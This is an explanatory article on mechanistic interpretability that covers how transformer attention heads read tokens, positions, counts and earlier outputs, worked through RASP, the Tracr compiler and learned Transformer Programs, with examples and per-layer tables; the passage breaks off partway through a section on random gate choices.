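# What transformer attention heads read: tokens, positions, counts and earlier outputs, layer by layer

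## How attention heads read categories and quantities

Most large language models are transformers, which are neural networks that process sequences. Transformers characteristically use attention heads, small mechanisms that carry information from one place in a sequence to another. Heads take in vectors produced by earlier parts of the network, not the raw text. These vectors can encode which word is at a given place, where that place is in the sequence, how many times something occurs, or what an earlier head has fetched. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to recover the algorithms inside trained networks, can therefore sort heads by the information they take in. To do so, they have to distinguish information that names something from information that measures something, and the two are easy to confuse.

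### Tokens, positions and the residual stream

Text enters a transformer as tokens, which are items from a fixed vocabulary. A token may be a word, a piece of a word or, in small experimental models, a single digit or letter. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of the name "Ralph", which may be one token after a space but two tokens, "R" and "alph", without one. The network replaces each token with a vector of numbers, its embedding. This embedding is the same wherever the token appears, so the standard design adds a second vector that depends on the token's position in the sequence. Positions start at 0.

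The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has several attention heads that work in parallel, followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP). The MLP is a small network that multiplies a vector by one matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function and multiplies the result by another matrix. It processes each position separately, so only the heads move information between positions. A "component" is one head or one MLP.

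Components add their results to the vectors they receive. They do not replace them. Writing $x$ for the vectors at the start of a layer, and leaving out a rescaling step called layer normalization, a layer computes

$$x' = x + \sum_{h} \mathrm{head}_h(x), \qquad x'' = x' + \mathrm{MLP}(x').$$

This running total is the residual stream. At any depth, it equals the original embedding plus everything earlier components have written. Elhage and colleagues describe it as a communication channel because it does no processing of its own. A component reads from the stream by multiplying it by a matrix that picks out certain directions, and writes to it by adding a vector. That vector stays in the stream unless a later component cancels it.

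The directions in the residual stream are unlabelled, which makes it hard to tell what a head reads. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones, while a single head often works in only 64 or 128, so two heads can in principle use separate subspaces. But Elhage and colleagues estimate that by layer 25 of a 50-layer model, the earlier MLPs have about 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so their outputs overlap. Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023), in *Learning Transformer Programs*, give this overlap as a reason why it is so hard to trace information from one component to another. In response, they trained small transformers, called Transformer Programs, in which every variable has its own address.

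### Where a head looks and what it brings back

At every position a head computes three vectors, each by multiplying the residual stream with a learned matrix. The query stands for what the current position is looking for, the key for what a position offers as a match, and the value for what it hands over if it does match. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the paper that introduced the transformer, combines them like this:

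$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

The rows of $Q$, $K$ and $V$ hold the queries, keys and values of all positions, and $d_k$ is the length of a key. For each position, the head takes the dot product of its query with every key, which gives a high score where the two vectors agree. Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$ corrects for a loss of performance that unscaled dot products suffer when keys are long. The softmax function then turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1, and the head returns the average of the values under those weights. If $A_{ij}$ is the weight that position $i$ gives to position $j$, and a last matrix $W_O$ writes the result back to the stream, then

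$$\mathrm{head}(x)_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, x_j W_V W_O .$$

Many language models also apply a causal mask, which lets a position give weight only to itself and earlier positions. Without the mask, attention is bidirectional. *Tensor Product Attention Is All You Need* (2025) still starts from the attention formula, with separate query, key and value matrices for each head so that different heads can attend to different kinds of information.

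The query and key determine where a head attends, and the value determines what information it moves. Elhage and colleagues stress that these two operations are completely separate. They imagine running a model that has attention heads but no MLPs, recording every attention weight, then running it again with those weights frozen. The output of the second run is a linear function of the input tokens, so all the nonlinearity in the heads comes from computing the attention weights.

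The separation causes a peculiar kind of error. Suppose one head in a one-layer model attends from "in" or "at" to an earlier "keep", making "mind" a more likely continuation of "keep … in" and "bay" a more likely continuation of "keep … at". The same head must then also make "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely, because what it reads from "keep" does not depend on which word it attends from. Elhage and colleagues often found such errors when they multiplied out the weights of their one-layer models.

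Classifying an attention head requires three entries, one each for its query, key and value. A head can use positions to choose where it looks and then retrieve a token's identity, so "reads positions" and "reads tokens" may both be true of it.

### RASP: attention as selecting and aggregating

Attention weights that range continuously between 0 and 1 are awkward to reason about by hand. *Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) replaces them with yes-or-no choices in RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language), a small programming language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. A program starts from two sequences, `tokens` and `indices` (the positions). Ordinary calculations at each position represent MLPs, and information can move between positions only through `select` and `aggregate`.

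`select` takes a sequence of keys, a sequence of queries and a predicate, meaning a test that a key and a query either pass or fail. It returns a table with a row for each query position and a column for each key position, marked true wherever the test holds. On the input "hey", `select(indices, indices, <)` marks, for every position, the positions before it:

$$\begin{bmatrix} F & F & F\\ T & F & F\\ T & T & F \end{bmatrix}$$

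`aggregate` takes such a table and a sequence of values, and averages the selected values in each row. With the values [1, 2, 3], the table above gives [0, 1, 1.5]. The top row selects nothing, so it gets the default of 0. The middle row selects only the 1, which passes through unchanged, and the last row averages 1 and 2. Because a single selected value passes through unchanged, a program can move letters around without averaging them.

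Another operation, `selector_width`, returns the number of true entries in each row, without using any values. Applied to `select(tokens, tokens, ==)` on the input "hello", it gives [1, 1, 2, 2, 1], the number of times each letter occurs. The short code in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023), written for a variant of the language, shows the arithmetic most clearly. If $A$ is the table of zeros and ones, $v$ is the values and $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones, the width is $A\mathbf{1}$ and the average is $Av$ divided, row by row, by this width.

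*Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (2024) has a table matching parts of RASP to parts of the transformer, such as selectors to attention matrices. It calls these correspondences rough, which seems right. Weiss and colleagues trained transformers on eight tasks, including reversing, sorting and counting, using the number of layers and heads that their RASP programs called for. Most reached at least 99.5% accuracy, but the learned attention fully matched the program's on only one task, which involved counting. A RASP program shows one way a transformer of a given size can do a task, but not whether a trained transformer does it that way.

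Tracr (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) is a compiler that turns a RASP program into the weights of a working transformer. Researchers know the resulting network's algorithm in advance, so they can check their interpretability methods against it.

### Names, ordered labels and quantities

A compiler has to specify how to write each variable into the residual stream, which a RASP programmer can leave open. A variable is a named piece of information held at every position, and Tracr stores it in one of two ways. A categorical variable takes one of a fixed set of unordered values. Tracr stores it as a one-hot vector with one dimension per possible value, where the dimension for the actual value is 1 and the rest are 0. A numerical variable is a quantity, and Tracr stores it as the size of the vector along a single dimension.

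Categories and quantities both appear in a program that computes, at each position, the share of tokens so far that are "x". The compiled model's residual stream has 14 dimensions. Twelve hold the input embeddings, which encode tokens and positions as one-hot vectors. An MLP reads the token and writes 1 to the thirteenth dimension if it is "x" and 0 otherwise. An attention head then averages those numbers over the positions so far and writes the result to the fourteenth. For the sequence x, a, c, x, the results are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2.

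Averaging works for quantities because the average of several numbers is also a number. The average of the one-hot vectors for "a" and "c" has a half in each of two places, so it doesn't represent any token. Tracr therefore allows categorical values only in heads that attend to at most one token. An ordinary transformer has no such rule and can make use of combined one-hot vectors. For example, summing the vectors for a whole sequence gives the number of times each token occurred, which is a set of quantities rather than a category.

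Numerals invite confusion, since the same "5" can be any of several things. As a token, it is a name. If someone replaced every digit in a copying or counting exercise with a different letter, the exercise would not change. (A network trained on arithmetic might well learn to store something like the size of 5, but that has to be found by experiment and does not follow from the shape of the symbol.)

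Positions are ordered labels, with 5 falling between 4 and 6. Under a one-hot encoding, the vector for position 5 is equally far from the vectors for 4 and 0, so the order exists only in the rule that matches queries with keys. Other encodings build the order into the geometry of the vectors. Elhage and colleagues point out that shifting a sinusoidal position vector by a fixed number of places rotates it, so one matrix can pick out the previous position anywhere in the sequence.

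A count of 5 is a quantity. It is the sum of five ones, and another match would make it 6.

What a variable means does not determine whether a network stores it as a category or a quantity. Lindner and colleagues used the Tracr compiler to build a transformer that sorts sequences of distinct tokens. For each token, the model counts how many others are smaller and uses that count as the token's target position. In [3, 1, 2], two tokens are smaller than 3, so 3 belongs at position 2, counting from 0. The compiler stored the target position as a category, using a one-hot vector. Lindner and colleagues then compressed the model into a narrower stream by training a single projection matrix while all the other weights stayed frozen. The compressed model still sorted almost perfectly, but its layer outputs had a cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with those of the original, where 1 would mean the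 same direction. They traced the gap to the target position, which the compressed model seemed to store as a number on one dimension. This is one tiny model with a hand-written algorithm, so it is weak evidence of how often such a switch happens.

### Copying and counting in [1, 5, 1, 2]

Take the sequence [1, 5, 1, 2], with positions 0 to 3, and suppose the task is to copy to each position the token just before it. The head reads positions as both query and key, with the test "key equals query minus one", and reads tokens as the value:

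$$A_{\text{copy}}=\begin{bmatrix} 0&0&0&0\\ 1&0&0&0\\ 0&1&0&0\\ 0&0&1&0 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad \text{output} = [\,\text{none},\,1,\,5,\,1\,].$$

Each row after the top one contains a single 1, so each output is an exact copy of one token. Position 0 has no token before it, but a real head cannot attend to nothing because softmax weights must sum to 1. Tracr therefore uses a special beginning-of-sequence token that receives the attention whenever no other token qualifies. Similar heads appear in trained models. For example, one of the few mainly positional heads in Elhage and colleagues' one-layer models attends to either the current token or the previous one.

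Now suppose the task is to report, at each position, how often its token occurs in the sequence. The head reads tokens as both query and key, and the test is equality:

$$A_{\text{count}}=\begin{bmatrix} 1&0&1&0\\ 0&1&0&0\\ 1&0&1&0\\ 0&0&0&1 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad \text{row sums} = [\,2,\,1,\,2,\,1\,].$$

The value is the constant 1 at every position, and the answer is the sum along each row. Both occurrences of the token 1 have to contribute. A head that can select only one position would return the same constant whether there were two matches or twenty, so it cannot count alone. Several such heads could count together if each fetched the token from one fixed position and an MLP did the comparison and addition, but this would require a head for every position. The example also assumes bidirectional attention. Under a causal mask, the first 1 could not attend to the later 1, and the output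 would be [1, 1, 2, 1].

A standard head averages values instead of adding them. One match and two matches both average to 1, so the head as described would output [1, 1, 1, 1] and lose the count. RASP and Tracr solve this by again using the beginning-of-sequence token. The head attends to that token as well as to the $w$ matches, and the value is 1 at that token and 0 everywhere else. The average is then $1/(1+w)$, which for this sequence is [1/3, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2]. An MLP takes the reciprocal and subtracts 1 to get [2, 1, 2, 1]. When no such token is available, Weiss and colleagues' program needs a second head to check whether position 0 was among the matches. Their trained networks support this to a degree, with an average accuracy on counting without the token of 99.9% for two heads and 91.9% for one.

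Friedman and colleagues use separate types of component for copying and counting. A categorical head in a Transformer Program selects the nearest matching position and copies a categorical value from it. A numerical head adds up a numerical value over all matching positions without averaging, which combines the work of a head and an MLP in one step. Despite the name, a numerical head's keys and queries are still categorical. In the counting example, the head finds matches by comparing names, and only the value it adds up is a quantity. The only numerical variable at the input is the constant 1, so a numerical head in the first layer can only count, while one in a later layer can also add up the results of earlier numerical heads.

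The inputs of these heads have names, and one-hot vectors called read gates select which ones each head reads. Researchers can therefore go through a trained program and count how often the heads at each layer read tokens, positions, counts or the outputs of earlier components as query, key and value. Researchers can also check whether the connections between components are modular, with groups of components more tightly connected to one another than to the rest of the network. In ordinary transformers the inputs have no such names, so researchers have to infer what a head reads. They can do this from the weights, with measures such as composition scores, which estimate how strongly one component's output feeds another's input, or by changing the input or the activations and observing the effect on the head.

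## Transformer Programs: heads with named inputs

Friedman and colleagues make a head's inputs readable by restricting the transformer before training. The restrictions ensure that most components of the trained model, called a Transformer Program, translate directly into code, so nobody has to infer what a head reads. The restrictions also make these heads weaker than ordinary ones.

### An address for every variable

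An ordinary component adds its output to a stream that everything else also writes to. In a Transformer Program, each component appends its output as new dimensions at the end, and no other component ever writes there. If a layer consists of a single head $h$, the stream grows from $x$ to

$$x' = [\,x\,;\,h(x)\,].$$

This is equivalent to adding the output to a stream with blank space reserved for it, an idea Friedman and colleagues took from Tracr.

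The stream begins with two categorical variables, `tokens` and `positions`. Each is a one-hot vector of length $k$, where $k$ is the number of values a categorical variable may take. Every categorical head adds another $k$-dimensional variable, so with $L$ layers of $H$ such heads the final stream has $(2 + LH)k$ dimensions. With two layers, one head per layer and $k = 10$, the stream holds four variables in 40 dimensions. With 12 layers of 12 heads and $k = 1{,}000$, it would need 146,000 dimensions, whereas an ordinary stream keeps the same width at every layer.

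### Read gates and the predicate matrix

A head has to pick one variable out of this stream for each of its query, key and value. It does so with a read gate, a vector $\pi$ that has one entry for each of the $m$ variables available at that layer:

$$\pi \in \{0,1\}^m, \qquad \sum_{r=1}^{m} \pi_r = 1.$$

Exactly one entry is 1. The gate determines the whole projection matrix, which is a stack of $k \times k$ identity matrices, each multiplied by its gate entry:

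$$W = \begin{bmatrix} \pi_1 I_k \\ \vdots \\ \pi_m I_k \end{bmatrix}, \qquad x_i W = \sum_{r=1}^{m} \pi_r\, x_i^{(r)}.$$

Here $x_i^{(r)}$ is the one-hot vector of variable $r$ at position $i$. Only one term of the sum is nonzero. If the variables are `tokens` and `positions`, in that order, the gate $(0, 1)$ returns the `positions` vector unchanged and discards the `tokens` vector. An ordinary projection matrix can blend any directions in the stream, but this one has only $m$ possible settings. Each head has three gates, $\pi_Q$, $\pi_K$ and $\pi_V$, which produce the matrices $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$. The location of the 1 in each gate shows which variable the head reads.

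The gates fix which variables the head compares, and the predicate matrix fixes which of their values match. It is a $k \times k$ table of zeros and ones, with a row for each query value and a column for each key value, and every row contains exactly one 1. The head scores all pairs of positions at once:

$$S = x W_Q\, W_{\text{predicate}}\, (x W_K)^{\top}.$$

Because the vectors on both sides are one-hot, this product looks up cells in the table. If position $i$ has query value $a$ and position $j$ has key value $b$, then $S_{ij}$ is the entry in row $a$, column $b$. An identity matrix tests whether the two values are equal. A matrix with ones just below the diagonal tests whether the key is one less than the query, which is the test a head needs to find the previous position.

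Each query value therefore matches a single key value, although several query values may share a key value. This keeps the code short but makes some common comparisons awkward. For example, a single head cannot test "less than", which several RASP programs use for sorting, because a query of 5 would have to match every key from 0 to 4. In preliminary experiments, Friedman and colleagues allowed several ones per row. Accuracy was similar, but they found the programs harder to understand.

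### Heads that copy and heads that add

Even with one matching key value, there may be many matching positions. A categorical head chooses one of them with hard attention, which puts all the weight on the highest-scoring position:

$$A_i = \text{One-hot}\left(\arg\max_j S_{ij}\right).$$

Every score is 0 or 1, so positions can tie. Friedman and colleagues break ties by multiplying each score by a factor. In most of their experiments, this factor falls with distance, from 1 for adjacent positions to $1/N$ at distance $N$, where $N$ is the sequence length, so the head selects the closest match. A position's own factor is also $1/N$, so a head selects its own position only if no other position matches.

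When nothing matches, the head defaults to the first token, because the scoring rule adds $1 - \max_j S_{ij}$ to that token's score. This term is 1 in a row without matches and 0 in any other row. The first token is normally a beginning-of-sequence marker, so copying it in effect means "not found".

A numerical head finds its matches in the same way, by comparing categorical variables, but then adds up a numerical variable over all of them:

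$$\text{out}_i = \sum_{j=1}^{N} S_{ij}\,\text{var}[j].$$

In the code, the constant 1 that first-layer heads add up is a variable called `ones`. For the earlier example, [1, 5, 1, 2], the result is [2, 1, 2, 1]. A head in the next layer could compare the tokens again but read those counts as its value, which would give [4, 1, 4, 1]. A query that matches nothing gets 0.

Every numerical variable is therefore a whole number within known limits. A first-layer count cannot exceed the sequence length $N$, and a sum of such counts cannot exceed $N^2$. Friedman and colleagues built the heads this way so they could list every input a later component might receive.

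Keys and queries must be categorical, and a count is numerical, so no head can search for another position with the same count as the current one. An MLP must first convert the count to a categorical value, since no other component of a Transformer Program can.

### MLPs as lookup tables

Each MLP in the experiments reads two variables, either both categorical or both numerical, and writes one categorical variable. Its read gates work like those of a head. Inside is an ordinary small network $f$ with one hidden layer and unrestricted weights, but only its highest-scoring output survives:

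$$z = \text{One-hot}\left(\arg\max f(x W_{\text{in}})\right).$$

The number of possible inputs is finite, so Friedman and colleagues can run $f$ on all of them and record the outputs in a table. With $k = 8$, two categorical variables give 64 combinations, two counts between 0 and 8 give 81, and two second-layer sums between 0 and 64 give 4,225. The table completely describes what the MLP does, however complicated the weights of $f$ are.

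In one learned program, which checks strings containing two types of bracket, such a table connects two heads. A first-layer head copies the previous token to each position. An MLP reads the current token and the copied one, and outputs 13, an arbitrary label, if a closing bracket directly follows an opening bracket of the other type. A second-layer head attends to positions with this label and copies it to later positions, where the string is still invalid.

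The final step is a linear classifier, which turns the variables at each position into an answer. It has a real-valued weight for each pairing of a categorical value with a possible answer, and it multiplies each numerical variable by a weight. It then adds up the results for each answer and picks the one with the highest total. In their conference slides, Friedman and colleagues describe the whole model as a discrete feature extractor followed by a continuous feature classifier. The classifier limits how readable the programs are, because the answer may depend on a sum of many learned weights even when every head has a clear meaning.

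### Training with choices that soften and harden

Gradient descent makes many small changes to a network's weights, but a gate that must be 0 or 1 cannot change by a small amount. Friedman and colleagues therefore train a probability distribution over programs. Each gate has $m$ adjustable real numbers $\phi_1, \dots, \phi_m$, one per variable, and each row of a predicate matrix has $k$ such numbers. Larger numbers make the corresponding choice more likely.

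At each training step, they draw a sample of all these choices with a method called Gumbel-Softmax. For a gate, the method adds random noise $g_r$ to each number, divides by a temperature $\tau$ and applies a softmax:

$$\tilde{\pi}_r = \frac{\exp\left((\phi_r + g_r)/\tau\right)}{\sum_{s=1}^{m} \exp\left((\phi_s + g_s)/\tau\right)}.$$

Suppose a gate chooses between two variables whose numbers are 2 and 1 after noise is added. At a temperature of 3, the gate takes the values 0.58 and 0.42, so the head reads a blend of both variables. At 0.01, the first value is almost exactly 1. The same method softens the choice of a single position in hard attention. Because every step is now smooth, gradient descent can adjust the underlying numbers to lower the expected prediction error.

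In the experiments on small algorithmic tasks, the temperature falls from 3.0 to 0.01 over 250 passes through the training data. It falls by the same factor at each step, so it reaches about 0.17 halfway through. Training one of these models takes five to fifteen minutes on a single graphics card.

Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026) warn in *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* that during the gradual hardening, later components may come to depend on a blend of variables that disappears as the temperature drops. They evaluate the soft model, the hardened model and the extracted code separately because the three can give different answers.

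### From weights to Python

After training, Friedman and colleagues keep the most probable option for every gate and predicate row, then convert the result into Python by a fixed procedure. Each predicate matrix becomes a function made of `if` statements, with one branch for all the query values that match the same key value. A library function, `select_closest`, performs the hard attention. Each MLP becomes a lookup table with the most common output as the default, so the code doesn't have to list those cases.

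The converter also recovers what many of the variables mean by following the connections between them from the input upwards. All categorical values are integers inside the model, but if a head copies `tokens`, its output must consist of tokens too, so the code can show it as letters or digits.

The best program for counting tokens has 324 lines, which simple pruning cuts to 160. The same pruning cuts a program for checking brackets of one type from 9,975 lines to 892. Standard debuggers work on this code, so a researcher can stop at any line and inspect each head's latest output. Friedman and colleagues concede that the larger programs can still be complicated and unintuitive, and suggest reading them as collections of features that can each be understood separately, rather than as single algorithms.

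### A learned program that looks up earlier pairs

The simplest learned example has two layers, with one categorical head in each and no MLPs. A causal mask hides later positions. The input alternates between letters and digits and ends with a letter. If that letter has occurred before, the program should output the digit that followed it, and otherwise an "unknown" answer. For the input a1b2b2a, the correct final output is 1.

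Friedman and colleagues print the extracted code, so readers can follow this input through both heads. Position 0 holds the beginning-of-sequence marker, shown as "start".

| Position | Token | First head copies | Second head copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | start | start |
| 2 | 1 | a | start |
| 3 | b | 1 | start |
| 4 | 2 | b | start |
| 5 | b | 2 | 2 |
| 6 | 2 | b | start |
| 7 | a | 2 | 1 |

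The first head reads `positions` as both query and key, and `tokens` as its value. Its predicate maps position 2 to position 1, position 3 to position 2, and so on, so each position receives the token before it, which for a digit is a letter.

The second head reads `tokens` as its query and the first head's output as its key. With the variables in the order tokens, positions, first head's output, its query gate is $(1, 0, 0)$ and its key gate is $(0, 0, 1)$. For the letter a, the code requires `attn_1_output == "a"`. At position 7, the only earlier position that meets this condition is position 2, because the first head copied an a there. The second head's value is again `tokens`, so it copies the 1 from position 2. For a letter that has not occurred before, no position matches and the head outputs the start marker, which the classifier can map to "unknown".

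Together the two heads form an induction head mechanism, in which the second head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it. Elhage and colleagues had already identified this mechanism in ordinary transformers, where researchers had to work out the connection between the heads from weights and attention patterns. In a Transformer Program, that connection is a single 1 in the second head's key gate.

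The code also shows that the first head sends position 9 to position 0 instead of position 8, which would otherwise be hard to notice. The error is harmless because position 9 is the last one in these ten-token sequences, and the second head there uses only the token as its query. Nothing depends on what the first head wrote, so training did not push the entry toward the correct value.

The program, the best of five that Friedman and colleagues trained from different random starting points, answered every example in a held-out test set correctly. They designed the task to bring out this kind of behaviour, and a model with two heads and no MLPs has few other ways to solve it. The example is therefore better evidence that the method can find a composition than that such compositions are common.

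### A learned program that counts

Friedman and colleagues also print part of a program for the Double Histogram task. At each position, the program must report how many different tokens occur as often as the token there. For the input [1, 5, 1, 2], the correct output is [1, 2, 1, 2]. The token 1 occurs twice and no other token does, so its answer is 1. The tokens 5 and 2 each occur once, so the answer for both is 2.

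A numerical head in the first layer counts the tokens, and an MLP then reads this count. Every MLP has two inputs, but this one has learned to read the same variable for both, so its code reduces to a single condition. It outputs 4 if the count is 0 or 1, and 0 otherwise. The result for the example is [0, 4, 0, 4].

These fours and zeros are arbitrary labels chosen by the MLP rather than quantities. Here 4 means "occurs once" and 0 means "occurs more than once". The classifier has separate weights for each label. The label 0 makes the answers 1 and 2 more likely and larger ones less likely, and the label 4 makes answers above 1 more likely. This is a sensible guess for short inputs, because if one token takes up several of the eight available places, there isn't much room for others to occur equally often.

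It is still a guess, though an exact method would fit within the same rules. An MLP could give every count its own label, and a numerical head in the next layer could then count how many positions share the current position's label. Dividing that total by the original count gives the number of different tokens with that count. In the example, two positions have a count of 1, and 2 divided by 1 is 2; two positions have a count of 2, and 2 divided by 2 is 1. The MLP in the learned program gives counts of 2 and 5 the same label, so it discards information this method needs. Other components of the program may keep that information, but at least this part is a statistical shortcut.

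A sorting program with more than 99% accuracy contains similar shortcuts. One of its first-layer heads matches the token 1 if the current position is near the start, and the token 4 if it is further along. If the head finds a 1, the classifier becomes more likely to place a 1 at the start of the sorted output. The head's query is a position and its key is a token, which would seem odd in a handwritten program but makes sense as a rule of thumb about where small and large values end up.

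### How well the programs perform

Friedman and colleagues tested the method on the seven tasks that Weiss and colleagues had used to illustrate RASP. The bracket tasks had inputs of up to 16 tokens, and the others up to 8. For each task, they tried several model sizes with five random starting points and chose the program that did best on validation data. They also repeated the search without numerical variables. Accuracy is the percentage of individual output positions that are correct.

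| Task | Required output | Layers | Heads per layer | Accuracy (%) | Accuracy with only categorical variables (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse | The input in reverse order | 3 | 8 | 99.79 | 99.75 |
| Histogram | How often each token occurs | 1 | 4 | 100.0 | 83.20 |
| Double Histogram | How many different tokens occur equally often | 3 | 4 | 98.40 | 55.89 |
| Sort | The input in order | 3 | 8 | 99.83 | 99.99 |
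| Most-Freq | Different tokens from most to least frequent | 3 | 8 | 75.69 | 64.13 |
| Dyck-1 | Whether brackets of one type are balanced so far | 3 | 8 | 99.30 | 99.43 |
| Dyck-2 | The same for two types of bracket | 3 | 4 | 99.09 | 99.17 |

The layer and head numbers belong to the programs in the main search. Half the heads in those programs are categorical and half are numerical.

Removing the numerical variables hurts the three tasks that depend on counting and changes the other four by less than 0.2 percentage points, as we would expect if a head that selects a single position cannot count by itself. The small change on the bracket tasks is more surprising, because the natural way to check brackets is to keep a running count of those still open. The programs evidently don't need this count on strings this short.

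A learned program can be highly accurate without using the expected algorithm. Weiss and colleagues' RASP programs for reversing and sorting need two layers with one head each, while the best learned programs have three layers with eight heads each. Scoring each position separately also makes the programs look more accurate. Lee and colleagues found much lower scores on some tasks when they required the whole output to be correct.

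Ordinary transformers beat Transformer Programs on every task except the two histogram tasks, perhaps because numerical heads have counting built in. When Friedman and colleagues increased the maximum length and the vocabulary from 8 to 16, both kinds of model got worse, but Transformer Programs fell further, ending more than 50 percentage points behind in the hardest setting. Friedman and colleagues mainly blame the training method, because for many of these tasks they could write a perfect Transformer Program by hand that training failed to find. They also acknowledge that hard attention may be less expressive than ordinary attention.

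The method did better on real text than these results might suggest. Friedman and colleagues tested it on named entity recognition, in which a model labels the words that refer to people, organizations, places or other named things. They used news sentences of at most 32 words and a vocabulary of 10,000. A single one-hot vector for so many words would be impractical, so they described each word by four categorical variables with 32 possible values each, and let the model learn which words shared a value. All the heads were categorical.

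The best program scored 76.1 on F1, which combines precision and recall. The best ordinary transformer tested scored 70.5, and a baseline that gave each word its most common label scored 66.2. Nearly all of the program's advantage over the transformer came from recall, the share of true entities that a model finds, which was 71.8% for the program and 62.7% for the transformer. Both models were small and started from the same pretrained word vectors, so the result shows only that the restrictions need not hurt performance at this scale.

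The program's heads also read variables whose values can be shared by several words. One head copies the third of the preceding word's four variables, counting from zero. One value of that variable covers "at", "In", "Saturday" and other words, so the variable alone doesn't distinguish them. When the head copies this value, the classifier favours labelling the next word as a location. Reading a token therefore gives a head less information here than in the algorithmic tasks, where every token has its own value.

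Friedman and colleagues also tried four text classification tasks. The programs did slightly better than ordinary transformers at sorting film reviews by sentiment and separating subjective from objective sentences, and slightly worse at classifying news by topic. At classifying questions by type, they scored 85.6%, against 88.6% for ordinary transformers. Only the question task is very informative about attention. On the other three, a simple model that ignored word order came within 1.2 percentage points of the Transformer Program, so the heads could add little.

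## What those heads read at each layer

One head in the induction program reads another head's output, but a single two-head example can't show how common such connections are. Friedman and colleagues counted them in programs trained on the RASP tasks. They used the read gates to calculate the share of heads at each layer that read each kind of variable as query, key or value. These shares are the programs' input profile.

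Every program in this count has three layers with eight heads per layer, four categorical and four numerical. Friedman and colleagues sort the variables into `tokens`, `positions`, the constant `ones`, outputs of earlier heads and outputs of earlier MLPs. Only numerical heads can read `ones`, and only as a value.

Friedman and colleagues pool the programs and give the shares to two decimals. Allowing for rounding, every share is a multiple of 1/24, so each layer seems to have 24 heads of each kind. Seven tasks would give 28, so one program is apparently missing, and they do not say which. The tables below convert the rounded shares back into numbers of heads.

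### What categorical heads match and copy

Each row of this table adds up to 24 heads. A dash marks a kind of variable that does not exist yet at that layer.

| Read as | Layer | Tokens | Positions | Earlier heads | Earlier MLPs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query | 1 | 5 | 19 | – | – |
| Query | 2 | 1 | 13 | 3 | 7 |
| Query | 3 | 1 | 14 | 4 | 5 |
| Key | 1 | 4 | 20 | – | – |
| Key | 2 | 1 | 20 | 3 | 0 |
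| Key | 3 | 7 | 13 | 2 | 2 |
| Value | 1 | 20 | 4 | – | – |
| Value | 2 | 10 | 0 | 9 | 5 |
| Value | 3 | 6 | 0 | 14 | 4 |

Most first-layer heads match positions and copy tokens. The table gives separate totals for queries, keys and values, so it doesn't show which gates belong to the same head. But positions serve as the query in 19 of the 24 heads and as the key in 20, so at least 15 heads must use them for both. Attention in these heads doesn't depend on the tokens, so it is the same for every input of a given length. By the same reasoning, at least 11 heads match positions with positions and also copy a token. The previous-token head in the induction program works this way, although a predicate matrix can also make each position attend to one other than its neighbour.

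Positions remain the most common key and query in the second and third layers. Each program has only four categorical heads per layer, so the 20 positional keys in the second layer must come from at least five programs, and the preference for positions is not limited to one or two tasks.

A head with a positional key can still have attention that depends on the input. The second layer has 20 positional keys but only 13 positional queries, so at least seven heads compare positions with something else. Such a head can use the result of an earlier computation to choose which position to read from. Friedman and colleagues give a handwritten program, adapted from Weiss and colleagues, that reverses a sequence this way. Its first head finds the end-of-sequence marker and copies the marker's position to all the other positions. An MLP subtracts the current position from the copied one, and a second-layer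 head uses the difference as its query, positions as its key and tokens as its value. If the marker is at position 5, the head fetches the token from position 4 when it is at position 1, and the token from position 3 when it is at position 2.

The first head in that program copies a position, which learned heads rarely do. Only four of the 24 categorical heads in the first layer read positions as their value, and none of the 48 in the higher layers do.

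Values change most with depth. The number of heads that copy tokens falls from 20 in the first layer to 10 in the second and 6 in the third, while the number that copy an earlier head's output rises from 0 to 9 to 14. An induction head instead reads an earlier head's output as its key. Only three heads in the second layer and two in the third do this, so heads in these programs mostly connect to earlier heads through their values. The RASP tasks don't require looking up what followed an earlier token, so induction heads might well be more common on other tasks.

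### What numerical heads match and add up

Numerical heads find matches by comparing categorical variables, so they read their queries and keys from the same kinds of variables as categorical heads do.

| Read as | Layer | Tokens | Positions | Earlier heads | Earlier MLPs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query | 1 | 9 | 15 | – | – |
| Query | 2 | 0 | 4 | 9 | 11 |
| Query | 3 | 1 | 3 | 14 | 6 |
| Key | 1 | 15 | 9 | – | – |
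| Key | 2 | 9 | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| Key | 3 | 7 | 0 | 3 | 14 |

All 24 numerical heads in the first layer read `ones` as their value. In the second layer, four read `ones` and 20 read the output of an earlier numerical head. In the third layer, five read `ones` and 19 read the output of an earlier numerical head.

A head that counts how often the current token occurs must use tokens as both query and key. At most nine first-layer heads can do this, because only nine have a token as their query. At least six others combine a positional query with a token key, so the position determines which token they count. At position 2, for example, such a head might count the 1s in the sequence, and at position 6 the 4s. This would be an odd way to write a histogram program, but it resembles the rule of thumb in the learned sorting program.

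Positions are poor keys for counting because each one occurs only once, so a first-layer numerical head with a positional key can never count past 1. In higher layers, a positional key lets a head fetch a count from a particular position, but only six numerical heads in the second layer have one, and none in the third do.

In the third layer, 14 of the 24 keys are MLP outputs, more MLP reads than anywhere else in the profile. With such a key, a head can count the positions that an MLP gave the same label. The exact method for the Double Histogram task described earlier needs a head that reads these labels as both query and key. At most six numerical heads in either of the higher layers could be doing this.

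### How often random gates would make the same choices

A head in the third layer has far more variables to choose from than one in the first. If $M$ is the number of MLPs per layer, each layer adds $4 + M$ categorical variables, one from every categorical head and one from every MLP. It also adds four numerical variables, one from each numerical head. Heads in the three layers can therefore choose among

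$$2, \qquad 6 + M, \qquad 10 + 2M$$

categorical variables, and among 1, 5 and 9 numerical ones. The first-layer numerical heads all read `ones` as their value because they have no alternative.

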